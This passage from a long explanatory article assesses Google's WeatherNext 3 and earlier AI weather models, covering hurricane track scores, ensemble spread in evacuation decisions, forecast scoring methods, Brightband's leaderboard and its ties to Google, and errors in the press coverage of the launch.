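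NHC's 2025 scores support the claim for Atlantic tracks. Google's average error at three days was 123 km, almost the same as the 121 km of ECMWF's physics-based model at two days. Google's three-day forecast was also about as accurate as NHC's official forecast roughly 63 hours ahead, so its gain over the human forecasters was smaller, at about nine hours.

For the 2026 season, Google increased the cyclone ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. The larger ensemble is more likely to include unlikely but dangerous outcomes. If the model gives a storm a 1% chance of strengthening very suddenly, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 members will show it, while about ten of 1,000 should.

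WeatherNext 3's ensemble has only 64 members, and making it much larger would take a lot of computing time. The older cyclone model makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so 1,000 members take less than 17 chip-hours. WeatherNext 3 would take about 420 chip-hours to produce 1,000 members at the speed Rasp and colleagues report, although the chips may not be the same type. NHC therefore has a practical reason to keep using the older model even if the new one is slightly more accurate.

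### How forecasters weigh one model against another

NHC issues a forecast every six hours during a storm. The forecast for the 12 UTC cycle is due by 15 UTC, but the 12 UTC GFS run isn't ready until about 16 UTC, so forecasters have to use the 06 UTC run.

They first correct that older run for what has happened since. If the run placed the storm at a certain point at 12 UTC and the storm is actually 30 km further east, NHC's software shifts the predicted track east to match and adjusts the predicted wind speed in a similar way. Google's scores are for forecasts that NHC had adjusted like this.

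WeatherNext 3 would need the same treatment. Its 06 UTC run is due on Google's cloud at 13:45, in time for the 15 UTC deadline, but its 12 UTC run isn't due until 19:45. The runs between them are too short for a five-day forecast.

Next, the forecasters compare the models. A simple method is to average their forecasts. If one model predicts landfall at a town, another 60 km east of it and a third 150 km east of it, the average is 70 km east. Averages are often more accurate than any single model because some of the errors cancel out. NHC also uses a method called HCCA, which gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects for their usual errors. In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA had the lowest five-day track error, at 301 km, ahead of Google's model and the official forecast.

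NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told the US broadcaster NPR that the center takes a "consensus approach" because every storm is difficult in its own way (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). A model with the best average for a season can still be wrong about the storm that is heading for a city.

The forecasters also try not to change the official forecast suddenly. Suppose a model moves the predicted landfall 150 km east in one run and back in the next. If NHC followed it both times, a county might order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. NHC usually moves its forecast part of the way and waits to see whether the next runs agree. When the model's change turns out to be correct, this caution makes the official forecast less accurate for a few hours.

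For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western islands of Hawaii in early September 2026, Google's model had much lower track errors than NHC or any other model, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts shifted far more than NHC's. A Hawaii county that followed every Google run would have had the most accurate track forecasts on average but would also have changed its plans most often.

This makes it harder to judge NHC by track error alone. From 2023 to 2025, NHC's Atlantic forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the main physics-based models and averages. Cangialosi and colleagues left Google's model out of that comparison because it had run for only one season.

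### The 2026 season

By 6 September 2026, Google's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry, using Franklin's figures, reported that its errors were up to 30% lower than NHC's at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were more accurate than both.

Nearly all the forecasts in those results came from older models, because Google had released WeatherNext 3 only days earlier.

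The figures are also based mostly on Pacific storms. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October, while the eastern Pacific had an exceptionally busy year. In 2025, Google's five-day track forecasts were much more accurate than NHC's in the eastern Pacific but slightly less accurate in the Atlantic. The 30% lead may therefore be due as much to where the storms were as to any improvement in the model.

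Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, came after the launch and hit Florida near Destin on 9 October as a Category 2. Physics-based models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while Google's model predicted from the start that it would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports results from HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina. HurriLab scored ensembles on how close their tracks were to the storm's actual path and whether the tracks differed from one another by a realistic amount. The score corrects for the number of members, so a 1,000-member ensemble has no automatic advantage over one with 64.

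All the current versions of Google's model almost tied for first place. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US government came next, and the physics-based ensembles were third by a wide margin. Three days ahead, Google's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles were at least 24 hours late.

The Google versions probably included WeatherNext 3, since Weather Lab had been showing it for a month. If so, Isaias is the best live evidence so far that the new model is good at predicting hurricane tracks. But the near tie suggests that it didn't predict this storm's track much better than its predecessor. Google did less well at predicting the storm's strength, for which Brennan said NHC's blended forecast was better.

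In mid-October, Franklin's preliminary figures still had Google ahead of NHC on tracks for the season as a whole. NHC published its official scores for 2025 at the end of March, so those for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. The final storm counts show how uneven the sample will be:

| 2026 season | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 10 | 20 |
| Hurricanes | 1 | 10 |
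| Major hurricanes | 1 | 8 |

The Atlantic figures come from NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and the Pacific figures come from WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The Atlantic had only one hurricane, so the season will provide little evidence of how well any model predicts strong storms there.

Because forecasters and journalists often refer to all of Google's cyclone models as "Google DeepMind", it is easy to give WeatherNext 3 credit for older results:

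| Result | Google model behind it |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Erin, August 2025 | The experimental cyclone model, later released as WeatherNext Cyclones |
| NHC's scores for 2025 | WeatherNext Cyclones, then WeatherNext 2 from October |
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | One of those two |
| Track lead to 6 September 2026 | Almost entirely models from before WeatherNext 3 |
| Hurricane Isaias, October 2026 | All current versions, probably including WeatherNext 3 |
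| Track lead to mid-October 2026 | Mostly earlier models; any share from WeatherNext 3 is unclear |

Several of the people who score Google's model have also worked on it. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Wallace Hogsett all co-authored Google's *Nature* paper. Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026 after years as NHC's top science officer. Their involvement is a reason for some caution, but track error leaves little room for judgement, and anyone can recalculate it from the forecasts and NHC's record of where the storm went.

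### How WeatherNext 3 did in Google's own test

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 against WeatherNext 2 on tropical cyclones worldwide in 2024, using versions of both models not trained on data from that year. WeatherNext 3's average forecasts of track and strength were slightly but consistently better.

The improvement was larger for forecasts of storm size one to three days ahead. The researchers measured size by how far winds of at least 34 knots (63 km/h) reach from the centre in each direction. These tropical-storm-force winds are strong enough to make an evacuation dangerous, so a better size forecast helps officials judge when people need to be off the roads.

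The test compares WeatherNext 3 only with Google's previous model, so it doesn't directly show how the new model compares with NHC or with physics-based models. It also counts a forecast only if both models predicted the storm and the storm existed, so it doesn't penalize a model for missing a storm completely or predicting one that never formed.

The researchers also found that the members of WeatherNext 3's ensemble were too similar to each other in their forecasts of storm strength and size, more so than those of WeatherNext 2. They suspect that the new model, which is larger, may have learned the past storms in its training data too closely, which would make its forecasts of new storms overconfident.

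### Why too little spread matters in an evacuation

An official who orders an evacuation has to prepare for more than the most likely outcome. Suppose a county evacuates its low-lying areas if there is at least a 10% chance of a Category 3 hurricane (winds of at least 178 km/h). The ensemble's average forecast is 150 km/h, and storms like this one do average 150 km/h.

For the same average forecast, the chance of reaching Category 3 depends on how much the 64 members differ. If their spread is realistic, with a standard deviation of 25 km/h, the chance is about 13%, so around eight members would show a Category 3 storm and the county would evacuate. If the members are too similar, with a standard deviation of only 15 km/h, the chance appears to be about 3%, so two members would show a Category 3 storm and the county would tell people to stay at home.

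Too little spread in storm size causes a similar problem with timing. Suppose a hurricane is heading straight for a town at 20 km/h and its centre should arrive at 18:00. Tropical-storm-force winds will arrive at 08:00 if they reach 200 km from the centre, and at 03:00 if they reach 300 km. If every ensemble member has a radius between 180 and 220 km, people would seem to have until about 07:00 to leave safely, even if a 300 km radius was a real possibility.

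Adding members wouldn't solve this, because 1,000 members that are too similar would give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Users can partly correct the problem by comparing past forecasts with what happened and widening the forecast range to match, though they would need data from many storms to do it well.

NHC's best-known graphic, the forecast cone, shows where the centre of the storm will probably go. It avoids the problem because NHC sets its width from the errors in its own forecasts over the past five years, not from an ensemble's spread. A narrow bundle of tracks on Weather Lab therefore doesn't make the cone narrower. At each lead time, NHC draws a circle that would contain two-thirds of those errors. In the Atlantic in 2026, the circle's radius is 176 km at three days and 370 km at five.

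NHC's scores for Google's model wouldn't reveal the weakness either, because they cover only the ensemble average. The model has the lowest track error, but the scores don't test whether its probabilities are equally reliable.

### Why Google leaves warnings to national services

Google tells users to follow official agencies when lives are at risk. Rasp and colleagues include a disclaimer that WeatherNext is an experimental system whose predictions "are not official severe weather warnings". Google DeepMind gives similar advice in its post about the *Nature* paper.

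Google doesn't explain this policy in detail, but there are good reasons for it. Hurricane warnings cover hazards that WeatherNext 3 doesn't forecast, such as storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along the coast. NHC issues watches for surge and dangerous winds about 48 hours before they are expected to arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. Its forecasters also know when a reconnaissance aircraft has just found a storm to be stronger than the models assumed.

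People also need one clear message, because if Google issued warnings that differed from NHC's, coastal residents would have to decide which to believe. Brennan says part of the forecaster's job is to translate the forecast into the hazards people will face.

John Cangialosi, the NHC forecaster who led the review of the 2025 season, told CNN (2025) that AI is "an amazing tool" but makes mistakes like any other method. Cangialosi said no AI model can give exactly the right answer for a storm's track, strength, structure or, most importantly, impacts.

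### What agencies think of relying on a private model

NHC officials have described Google's model mainly as one good source among several. Brennan says their team regularly gives Google feedback to help improve the model. Cangialosi and colleagues expect AI models to become more reliable and more influential in hurricane forecasting. Neither they nor Brennan discusses what NHC would do if Google stopped supplying forecasts or started charging for them.

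NHC could cope without Google's forecasts because it has all its other models, but it would probably lose some accuracy. In 2025, no other individual model was nearly as accurate as Google's for Atlantic forecasts one to three days ahead. The US government could also run Google's open cyclone models itself, but not WeatherNext 3.

NOAA is also developing its own AI models. Its AI ensemble based on GFS appeared in December 2025, and 2026 is its first hurricane season. It forecast Isaias's track much better than the government's physics-based ensemble did, but not as well as Google's models. It gives NHC a public alternative to Google's models, and its results for the rest of the season will help show how much accuracy NHC would lose by relying on it.

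Some forecasters worry more about how the model works than about who owns it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that it was uncomfortable not to know why the model gets the right answer. With a physics-based model, a forecaster who doubts a predicted turn to the north can look for the winds that cause it and check them against observations. A forecaster can do part of this check with Google's model, which also predicts the surrounding winds. But the model predicts the storm's position and strength directly, so the winds it predicts may not be the reason for its storm forecast.

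## How the live forecasts have scored

Google tested WeatherNext 3 on six weeks of live forecasts in July and August 2026, and on all of 2024. Google says the model led in both tests and on a public leaderboard run by Brightband, a San Francisco company. The margins in Google's own tests range from about 5% to 60%, and much of that variation comes from which measurements the forecasts were scored against.

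### How to score an ensemble

If a forecast is 21°C and the thermometer reads 19°C, the error is 2°C. An ensemble gives 64 temperatures, so its score has to reflect both their distance from the reading and their spread. Rasp and colleagues mainly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

M is the number of members, the x values are their forecasts and y is the observed value. The formula takes the average distance between the members' forecasts and the observed value, then subtracts half the average distance between the members' forecasts. Lower scores are better, and scores for temperature are in degrees.

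Suppose three small ensembles forecast the temperature and the reading is 19°C:

| Members (°C) | Average distance from 19°C | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 18, 20, 22 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 21, 21, 21, 21 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9, 15, 23, 29 | 7 | 4.25 | 2.75 |

The top two ensembles miss the reading by the same amount on average, but the one with some spread scores better because its members fall on both sides of the reading. The bottom ensemble's members do too, but their range is too wide to be very useful.

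Google's percentages are reductions in average CRPS. If one model averages 1.5°C and another 0.9°C, the second has a 40% lower error, which doesn't mean it is right 40% more often.

Google also uses the Brier score for yes-or-no events such as rain. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

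Google trained WeatherNext 3 to minimise CRPS, which is also the main score used to compare the forecasts. The comparison with AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, is fair because ECMWF trained that model in a related way. The comparison with ENS, the physics-based ensemble, is less fair because ENS had no such training.

### What counts as the truth

An analysis is convenient to score against because it covers the whole globe, but WeatherNext 3 starts from ECMWF's analysis and was trained to predict it. If the analysis is usually 1°C too warm in a valley, a model that repeats the error scores well there.

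Weather stations avoid this problem but measure only one spot. *How Metrics Are Computed*, a guide to forecast scoring, gives the example of a grid cell with a station in its upland corner. The station will read cooler than the cell's average even if the forecast for the cell is perfect. Rasp and colleagues therefore adjusted the temperatures on the 0.25° and 0.1° grids for the difference in height between the grid and the station. Air typically cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so a 300-metre difference changes the temperature by about 2°C. The 5 km forecasts from the station head needed no adjustment because that part of the model already accounts for elevation.

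### The live test in July and August 2026

Rasp and colleagues used the live feeds of WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS to score the forecasts that started at 00 and 12 UTC each day from 1 July to 11 August. They chose those weeks because the production model's training data ended on 30 June.

| What they scored | Truth | WeatherNext 3 compared with AIFS ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air variables | ECMWF's starting data | About 10% lower error on average in the first week |
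| Surface variables | ECMWF's starting data | Lower error for most variables and lead times |
| Temperature and humidity | Airport stations kept out of training | Substantially lower error |
| Wind at 10 m | The same stations | At least 5% lower error |
| Rain | US radar | Lower error with the PARDIG version, but noisy data |
| Rain | Rain gauges | Clearly lower error with the PARDIG and IMERG versions |

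The 10% lead is the most reliable of these results. It covers the whole globe and every upper-air variable, and the researchers scored each model against its own version of the starting data, so neither had an obvious advantage.

Surface scores can depend heavily on the data used to check the forecasts. AIFS ENS at first looked far behind WeatherNext 3 because the researchers compared its 0.25° forecasts with ECMWF's 0.1° data. When they scored it against its own starting data on its own grid, its error dropped substantially. WeatherNext 3 still led on most variables, but by a smaller margin.

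Two of the other comparisons probably overstate WeatherNext 3's advantage. WeatherNext 2 had not trained on any data from ECMWF's upgraded system, while WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS both had. The live ENS forecasts came from ECMWF's open data, which has a 0.25° grid, coarser than the grid of about 9 km that ENS runs on. The gap at weather stations would probably have been smaller with the full-resolution forecasts available to subscribers.

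The test also lasted only 42 days. Forecasts started every 12 hours, which gave 84 starting times, but consecutive forecasts cover nearly the same weather, so they amount to far fewer than 84 separate trials. At a lead time of 15 days, fewer than three forecasts fit into the period without overlapping. The test also took place entirely in the northern summer, so it can't show how well the model predicts a European winter storm or a North American cold spell. Rasp and colleagues see clear trends in the results but warn against reading much into small differences.

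Anyone with access to Google's archive can repeat the test, or extend it into the autumn.

### The tests on 2024

The 2024 tests cover all four seasons. Rasp and colleagues used a version of the model trained only on data through 2023 and compared it mainly with WeatherNext 2.

For the upper air, the new model's error was roughly 5% lower in forecasts several days ahead. This is estimated to equal about six hours of lead time, so a forecast for 78 hours ahead would be about as good as the old model's for 72. Weather forecasts have traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, so a six-hour gain would once have taken about two and a half years. Google had published its WeatherNext 2 research a little over a year earlier.

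WeatherNext 3 beat its predecessor on every surface variable that both models forecast, most clearly on temperature. Part of this advantage came from its finer grid. The old 0.25° grid and the new 0.1° grid share a point every half a degree, where the older forecasts don't need to be interpolated. WeatherNext 3 still had the lower error at those points, but by a smaller margin.

Temperature forecasts improved most at airport stations kept out of training. At short lead times, the station head's error there was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than that of ENS. Its humidity forecasts beat ENS by a similar amount. For wind speed, where station readings are noisy, the gain was only about 5%.

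Testing on unseen stations matters because a neural network could learn patterns specific to the stations it trains on. The station head did so only slightly, performing a few percent better at its training stations than at the others.

The comparison behind the 40% figure still favors WeatherNext 3, because Google trained the station head on thermometer readings, while the ENS forecasts were raw except for the height adjustment. Weather services rarely use raw forecasts. For decades they have used past errors to correct their models' output for individual places, which is called post-processing. If a national service has learned that ENS runs 2°C too warm at a certain airport, for example, it will subtract 2°C. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge this practice and say that building the correction into the model saves time and effort, but they didn't test WeatherNext 3 against corrected ENS forecasts.

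The 40% is a real gain for people who use raw model data, but the gain is unknown and probably smaller for those who already get a corrected local forecast.

The station head's forecasts could also be too warm in mountain valleys on cold, clear nights, when fruit growers need frost forecasts. To remove faulty readings from the training data, Google discarded temperatures more than 5°C away from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. Cold air can pool in a valley on a clear night and make it much colder than ERA5's coarse grid suggests, so the filter may have removed some true readings too. Google didn't apply the filter to the test data, so the scores include these nights, but the published averages don't show them separately.

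### What the rain percentages mean

Google has published five figures for rain:

| Figure | Where it appears | Measure | Truth | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | Paper, launch post | CRPS, six-hour totals | IMERG | WeatherNext 2 and ENS |
| Up to 30% | Paper, launch post | CRPS, six-hour totals | US radar | WeatherNext 2 and ENS |
| Up to 10% | Paper, launch post | CRPS, daily totals | Rain gauges | WeatherNext 2 and ENS |
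| Up to 50% | Developer documentation | CRPS and Brier score | IMERG | Physics-based models |
| Up to 50% | Launch post, on Google's products | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The 60%, 30% and 10% all apply to early lead times, and each is the largest gain in its test, not the average.

The 60% figure is the weakest evidence of better forecasts, because Google trained the model on IMERG, the satellite estimate used to score it. The rain forecasts behind the figure come from the PARDIG version, which was trained on Google's own estimate, but it shares a network with the IMERG version, and both estimates draw on the same satellite programme. For precipitation, WeatherNext 2 was trained only on ECMWF's data. If those data tend to show 3 mm of rain where IMERG shows 2 mm, a model trained on satellite estimates will score better against IMERG even if it predicts storms no more accurately.

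The radar results support this reading. The IMERG version of the forecast had the lowest error against IMERG, but the PARDIG version did better against radar in the United States. A forecast that closely matches IMERG therefore may not closely match actual rainfall.

The independent radar figure of 30% is much better evidence, though only for the parts of the contiguous United States with good radar coverage.

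The 10% figure against rain gauges is also independent, but it isn't directly comparable with the other two because it uses daily totals. If a model predicts 5 mm at 10 am and the rain comes at 4 pm, the six-hour totals are wrong but the daily total is right, so better timing counts for less in the gauge test. A gauge also measures rain at one small spot, and rainfall can vary across a single town, which adds error that no global model can remove.

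For someone outside the United States who wants to know how much rain will fall tomorrow, the 10% figure is probably the best guide of the three.

The two claims of 50% refer to different things. In its benchmark documentation, Google compares the model with physics-based forecasts and uses IMERG as the truth, so the problem with the 60% applies here too. Google repeats the number on its page about the model's benefits without saying what it scored the forecasts against. It's unclear why the documentation has 50% where the paper has 60%, but the 60% may come from the comparison with WeatherNext 2, which isn't physics-based.

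In the launch post, Google promises that people who plan a day or more ahead will see "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts" in its products. Those products blend several models. Google doesn't say how it measured accuracy, what data it checked the forecasts against, or which older forecast it compared them with, so nobody outside the company can check the claim as it stands.

Even a true 50% improvement in Brier score can come from a small change in the forecast. If the forecast chance of rain is 70% and it rains, the Brier score is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. A forecast of 79% would have scored about 0.044, roughly half as much, but most people would make the same plans on either forecast.

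The gains were largest for light rain, near the threshold that separates a wet six-hour period from a dry one. WeatherNext 3's probabilities were also more reliable than those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were both overconfident. Its forecast chances of at least 1 mm of rain in six hours closely matched how often that much rain fell, up to 15 days ahead. The researchers checked this reliability only against IMERG.

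Google's tests show better forecasts of whether it will rain, but they do not cover the downpours that cause floods. The highest threshold tested was 4 mm in six hours, which ordinary steady rain can exceed. Google left heavier rain for future work because there were too few cases to score reliably. The launch post says that AI forecasts often miss the boundaries of severe storms and presents the new training data as the solution.

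### Brightband's leaderboard

Google opens its launch post by calling WeatherNext 3 the most advanced and accurate global model so far, citing "independent live evaluations" by Brightband. Brightband publishes these evaluations on *Operational WeatherBench*, a public website that ranks AI and physics-based models. It scores the models' live forecasts every day with standard measures and has published the tools it uses.

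The name recalls *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark that Google Research developed with ECMWF to give researchers common data, scores and baseline forecasts for comparing models. Its scores follow the practice of the main weather centres. Stephan Rasp was the first author of both the WeatherBench 2 and WeatherNext 3 papers.

Google gives no score from Brightband's leaderboard. It also doesn't name the runner-up, the variables on which WeatherNext 3 led or the dates of the comparison in either the launch post or the documentation. A leaderboard can't measure which model is "most advanced". Brightband updates the ranking daily, so Google's undated claim doesn't establish where the model stands in December.

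Google doesn't say how long Brightband's evaluation lasted. Google dates WeatherNext 3 to 31 August in its release notes, three days before the announcement, which is too little time to check a forecast for a week ahead. Brightband must have had the forecasts earlier, scored past runs from the archive, or based the ranking on very short lead times. Early access seems the most likely, and it would not be improper.

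### How independent is Brightband?

Brightband is a separate company, but it has links with Google and with the paper. Rasp and colleagues thank Julian Green, Daniel Rothenberg, Ryan Keisler and Hans Mohrmann in their acknowledgements, without naming their employers or saying how they helped. Brightband's team page listed people with all four names in September 2025. Green is the chief executive and co-founded the company with Rothenberg and Keisler. Mohrmann is a data engineer.

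Green also used to work at Google. He was a product manager there and then a director at Google X, its laboratory for experimental projects, according to *Julian Green (MBA'98J)*, an alumni profile from the business school INSEAD. Google had earlier bought Jetpac, a travel app he founded. Rothenberg was an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google.

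None of this shows that Brightband favoured WeatherNext 3. The four may only have helped to connect Google's forecasts to the leaderboard. As a competitor, Brightband also has a commercial reason not to favour Google. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Brightband had raised $10 million and planned a paid product and an open-source forecasting model trained on raw weather observations.

Outsiders can check the scoring, which is the best protection against bias. Brightband's scoring tools are open, and anyone Google approves can get the forecasts. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence than a test that only Google could run. But Google uses the word "independent" in its launch post without mentioning that the paper thanks the people who run the leaderboard, which readers would want to know.

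### Outside tests since September

The only outside tests of WeatherNext 3 published by early December seem to be Brightband's leaderboard and HurriLab's comparison of tracks for Hurricane Isaias. The closest other study, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), compares the earlier WeatherNext 2 and other AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based system. Its main result is that the AI models forecast record-breaking heat better.

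The study is encouraging for WeatherNext 3 because it uses the same basic method as WeatherNext 2. The study's comparisons also include a statistically corrected forecast, which Google's station test lacked. But the researchers scored the live WeatherNext models against the data ECMWF uses to start its forecasts, as Google usually does, rather than against thermometer readings. The models they tested also did not produce 5 km temperatures, the main new feature for anyone worried about a heatwave in a particular town.

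*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026) examines how the rules of a test affect the ranking of the models. Tests of extremes are easy to get wrong, and a common mistake is to score only the days when an extreme occurred. If a city breaks its heat record on three days in a summer and a tester scores only those days, a useless model that predicts record heat every day will come first. The study of record heat also used a version of CRPS that concentrates on high temperatures, which lets a tester include false alarms.

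Brightband has a second benchmark, *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), whose authors also include people at The Weather Company and ECMWF. It provides a standard set of damaging weather events for testing any model. The paper argues that researchers otherwise tend to rely on global averages or on a few events they picked themselves. Testing WeatherNext 3 on a fixed list of floods and heatwaves would fill the largest gap in Google's own tests.

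### Faults that the scores don't show

Google calculates CRPS separately for each place and hour, so the score doesn't measure whether a forecast is consistent from one place or hour to the next. Suppose a two-member ensemble covers two towns 5 km apart. In a realistic ensemble, one member has 10°C in both towns and the other has 20°C in both. If one member instead had 10°C in the first town and 20°C in the second, and the other had the reverse, the CRPS for each town would be the same, although neither member would make sense as a weather map.

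Rasp and colleagues write that training on this score allows the model to "cheat" on how places and times vary together. Users may notice three results:

| Fault | Where it is worst | Uses it harms | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal patterns | PARDIG rain, station-head temperature | Maps of a single member, local rain patterns | The median, or IMERG rain |
| Jumps every six hours | Station-head temperature, and to some degree PARDIG and IMERG rain | Following one member from hour to hour | Percentiles, or the 0.1° temperatures |
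| Members too warm or too cold worldwide | Station-head temperature | Combining distant places | The 0.1° temperatures |

The hexagons come from the way the network represents the Earth. It does most of its calculations on a mesh of 40,962 points, spaced about 120 km apart, and then converts the result to much finer output grids. Traces of the mesh can remain in the forecasts, even in the ensemble mean, and are easiest to see in light rain. This could be a problem for a television forecaster showing a single member's rain map, because the showers might appear in a honeycomb pattern. It matters less to somebody who needs the total rain over a large river basin, because the model remains skilful over wider areas.

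The jumps appear because the model predicts six hours at a time and draws new random noise for each block. In a run that starts at 00 UTC, one block ends at 12:00 and the next begins at 13:00. A member's station-head temperature might rise steadily all morning, drop by a degree between those two hours, then keep rising. In western Europe, these hours are close to the warmest part of the day.

This can cause errors when people use the forecasts. To estimate the chance that tomorrow's highest temperature will pass 30°C, a user would normally take the highest hourly value in each member and count how many pass 30°C. If a member is half a degree too warm in one block and half a degree too cold in the next, the highest value will tend to come from the block that is too warm, so this method would overstate the chance of a hot day. An energy company that uses the hourly change in temperature to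 predict when people will switch on their heating would see sudden changes that have no cause in the weather.

The same random noise makes a member's station-head temperatures too warm or too cold worldwide, which matters most when adding up figures from many places. A gas supplier with customers in 20 distant cities can normally expect some of the errors to cancel out, because some cities will be warmer than forecast and others colder. If a member is too cold everywhere, its errors add up, and the range of possible total demand looks wider than it should.

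To fix this, Google added a training penalty for ensemble members whose global average was wrong. The penalty largely removed the problem for rain and cloud, but it made the hexagons worse for station temperatures, so Google left it out for those.

Most users won't see these faults, because BigQuery and Earth Engine carry only the mean and percentiles, and Google describes the jumps in the percentiles as relatively minor. Antarctica is an exception because it has so few weather stations that even the percentiles of the station-head temperatures are unreliable there. A research base there would do better with the 0.1° forecast.

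## How the press and forecasters received the release

Technology sites covered the launch of WeatherNext 3 within days, mostly restating Google's announcement. Few weather specialists seem to have commented publicly on the model since then, and the strongest expert criticism in the coverage concerned older AI models.

### How reporters covered the launch

Several sites relied almost entirely on the quotable explanations and round numbers in Google's launch post. Droid Life quoted Google at length to explain how the model differs from WeatherNext 2. 9to5Google also quoted at length, but it listed the dataset behind each of Google's three test results for rain, so readers could see that the 60% and 10% figures came from different comparisons. PhoneArena mostly paraphrased the announcement, as did Engadget in *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts*.

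Gizmodo reported in *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) that Google did not immediately reply to its request for comment. Neither Gizmodo nor the other sites with the most detailed coverage of the launch quoted an interview with the developers or an outside forecaster's opinion of the new model.

The most careful article was Gear Live's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026). Gear Live checked Brightband's benchmarks page and found WeatherNext 3 listed as the new leader, which shows that the model ranked first around 4 September. Gear Live also warned that the ranking covers routine forecasts, while Brightband tests severe weather separately, and that Google's rain percentages came from the team that built the model.

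Ars Technica followed on 8 September with *Update to Google’s AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026), which pointed readers to the technical paper. In France, Loupia (2026) correctly reported in *Google dévoile une IA météo ultra-précise avec données satellite en temps réel* that the 5 km resolution applies only to temperature and humidity. In Ukraine, Anton Kratiuk opened *Прогнози погоди стануть точнішими* ("Weather forecasts will become more accurate") with the 60% figure for rain and snow.

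### Errors in the coverage

Google's own documents contradict or qualify several statements in these articles:

| Statement | Where it appeared | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a 5 km grid | Engadget | Only temperature and dew point come at 5 km. |
| A 5 km grid shows which side of town will get rain | Gear Live | Rain forecasts come on a 10 km grid. |
| Wind speed comes at 25 km | Gizmodo, 9to5Google | Wind at 10 m and 100 m comes at 10 km, and only the upper-air winds come at 25 km. |
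| The model no longer waits for six-hourly US government data | PhoneArena | The data come from ECMWF, and every run still needs them. |
| Rain and snow forecasts are 60% more accurate | Kratiuk | Google reported error reductions of up to 60%, at early lead times and against one satellite dataset. |
| The forecasts are already in Search, Maps and Gemini | Loupia, Gear Live | Google said on 3 September that the rollout was beginning, and in November Google DeepMind's model page still described it as under way. |
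| People can experiment with the model in Weather Lab | Engadget | Weather Lab shows finished forecasts and doesn't let visitors run the model. |
| The original WeatherNext became open source in August | Engadget | Google released WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone model that month, and had already published the code of its first model, GraphCast. |

The wind error probably started with Google's announcement, because several sites published a version of it. PhoneArena's wording, "atmospheric variables, like wind speed", is closer to the truth, since winds higher up are on the coarser grid. The difference matters to wind farms because WeatherNext 3 forecasts turbine-height wind on the 10 km grid. An operator therefore gets about six forecasts for each 25 by 25 km area, rather than the one these articles implied.

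Gizmodo also presented the wind forecasts at 100 m as an addition, as Google had done, although WeatherNext 2 already made them.

### What 5 km resolution means

The 5 km figure is correct for temperature and dew point, but it describes how densely Google samples the forecast and is a poor guide to how small a weather system the model can predict. Rasp and colleagues write in their abstract that the model can forecast these two variables "at any location", taking local geography into account, so Google could have published them on a 2 km grid without changing the model.

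A thunderstorm on a hot afternoon might send cool air across half a city and lower the temperature there from 31°C to 23°C. The hills and coastline supply much of the extra detail in the 5 km forecast, but they are the same before and after the storm. To get the drop right, the model has to predict the storm itself, which it does on its coarser grids.

Google's published averages don't show how well the 5 km temperature forecasts track such sudden changes. Approved users could check by comparing archived forecasts with station readings on days with thunderstorms or cold fronts.

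### What "hourly" means

Reporters used "hourly" for two different improvements. WeatherNext 3 starts a new run every hour, and each run forecasts surface weather for every hour it covers. A model could do either without the other. For example, a forecast issued once a day could still list the temperature at 1 pm, 2 pm and 3 pm.

Both statements are true of WeatherNext 3's surface forecasts, although most runs stop at 48 hours, as Gear Live made clear.

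Hourly runs are also less new than the coverage suggests. The US government's regional HRRR model began running hourly on a 3 km grid in 2014. Google's advance was to run an AI ensemble every hour for the whole world, which matters most in countries without a regional model like HRRR.

### Whether the six-hour lag has gone

Ars Technica correctly wrote that satellite data shorten the lag between current conditions and a new forecast. Some lag remains because every run still depends on ECMWF's analysis.

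Gizmodo also got the main point right, reporting that the model takes in the satellite images "alongside traditional weather analysis data". Gear Live said in a heading that the model "skips the physics simulation". That's true of the forecast itself, but a physics model helps produce the analysis that the forecast starts from.

The wording of Google's launch post made this mistake easy to make. The post contrasts WeatherNext 3 with AI models that are "trained on data from numerical weather prediction (NWP) models", but WeatherNext 3 was trained on such data too. Rasp and colleagues write, more precisely, that earlier AI models were "exclusively initialized with and trained on analysis data".

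Satellite images make it possible for WeatherNext 3 to start a new forecast every hour. Gizmodo mistakenly credited station readings, the other addition, with helping to do this. The model uses those readings directly only in training.

### The rain percentages

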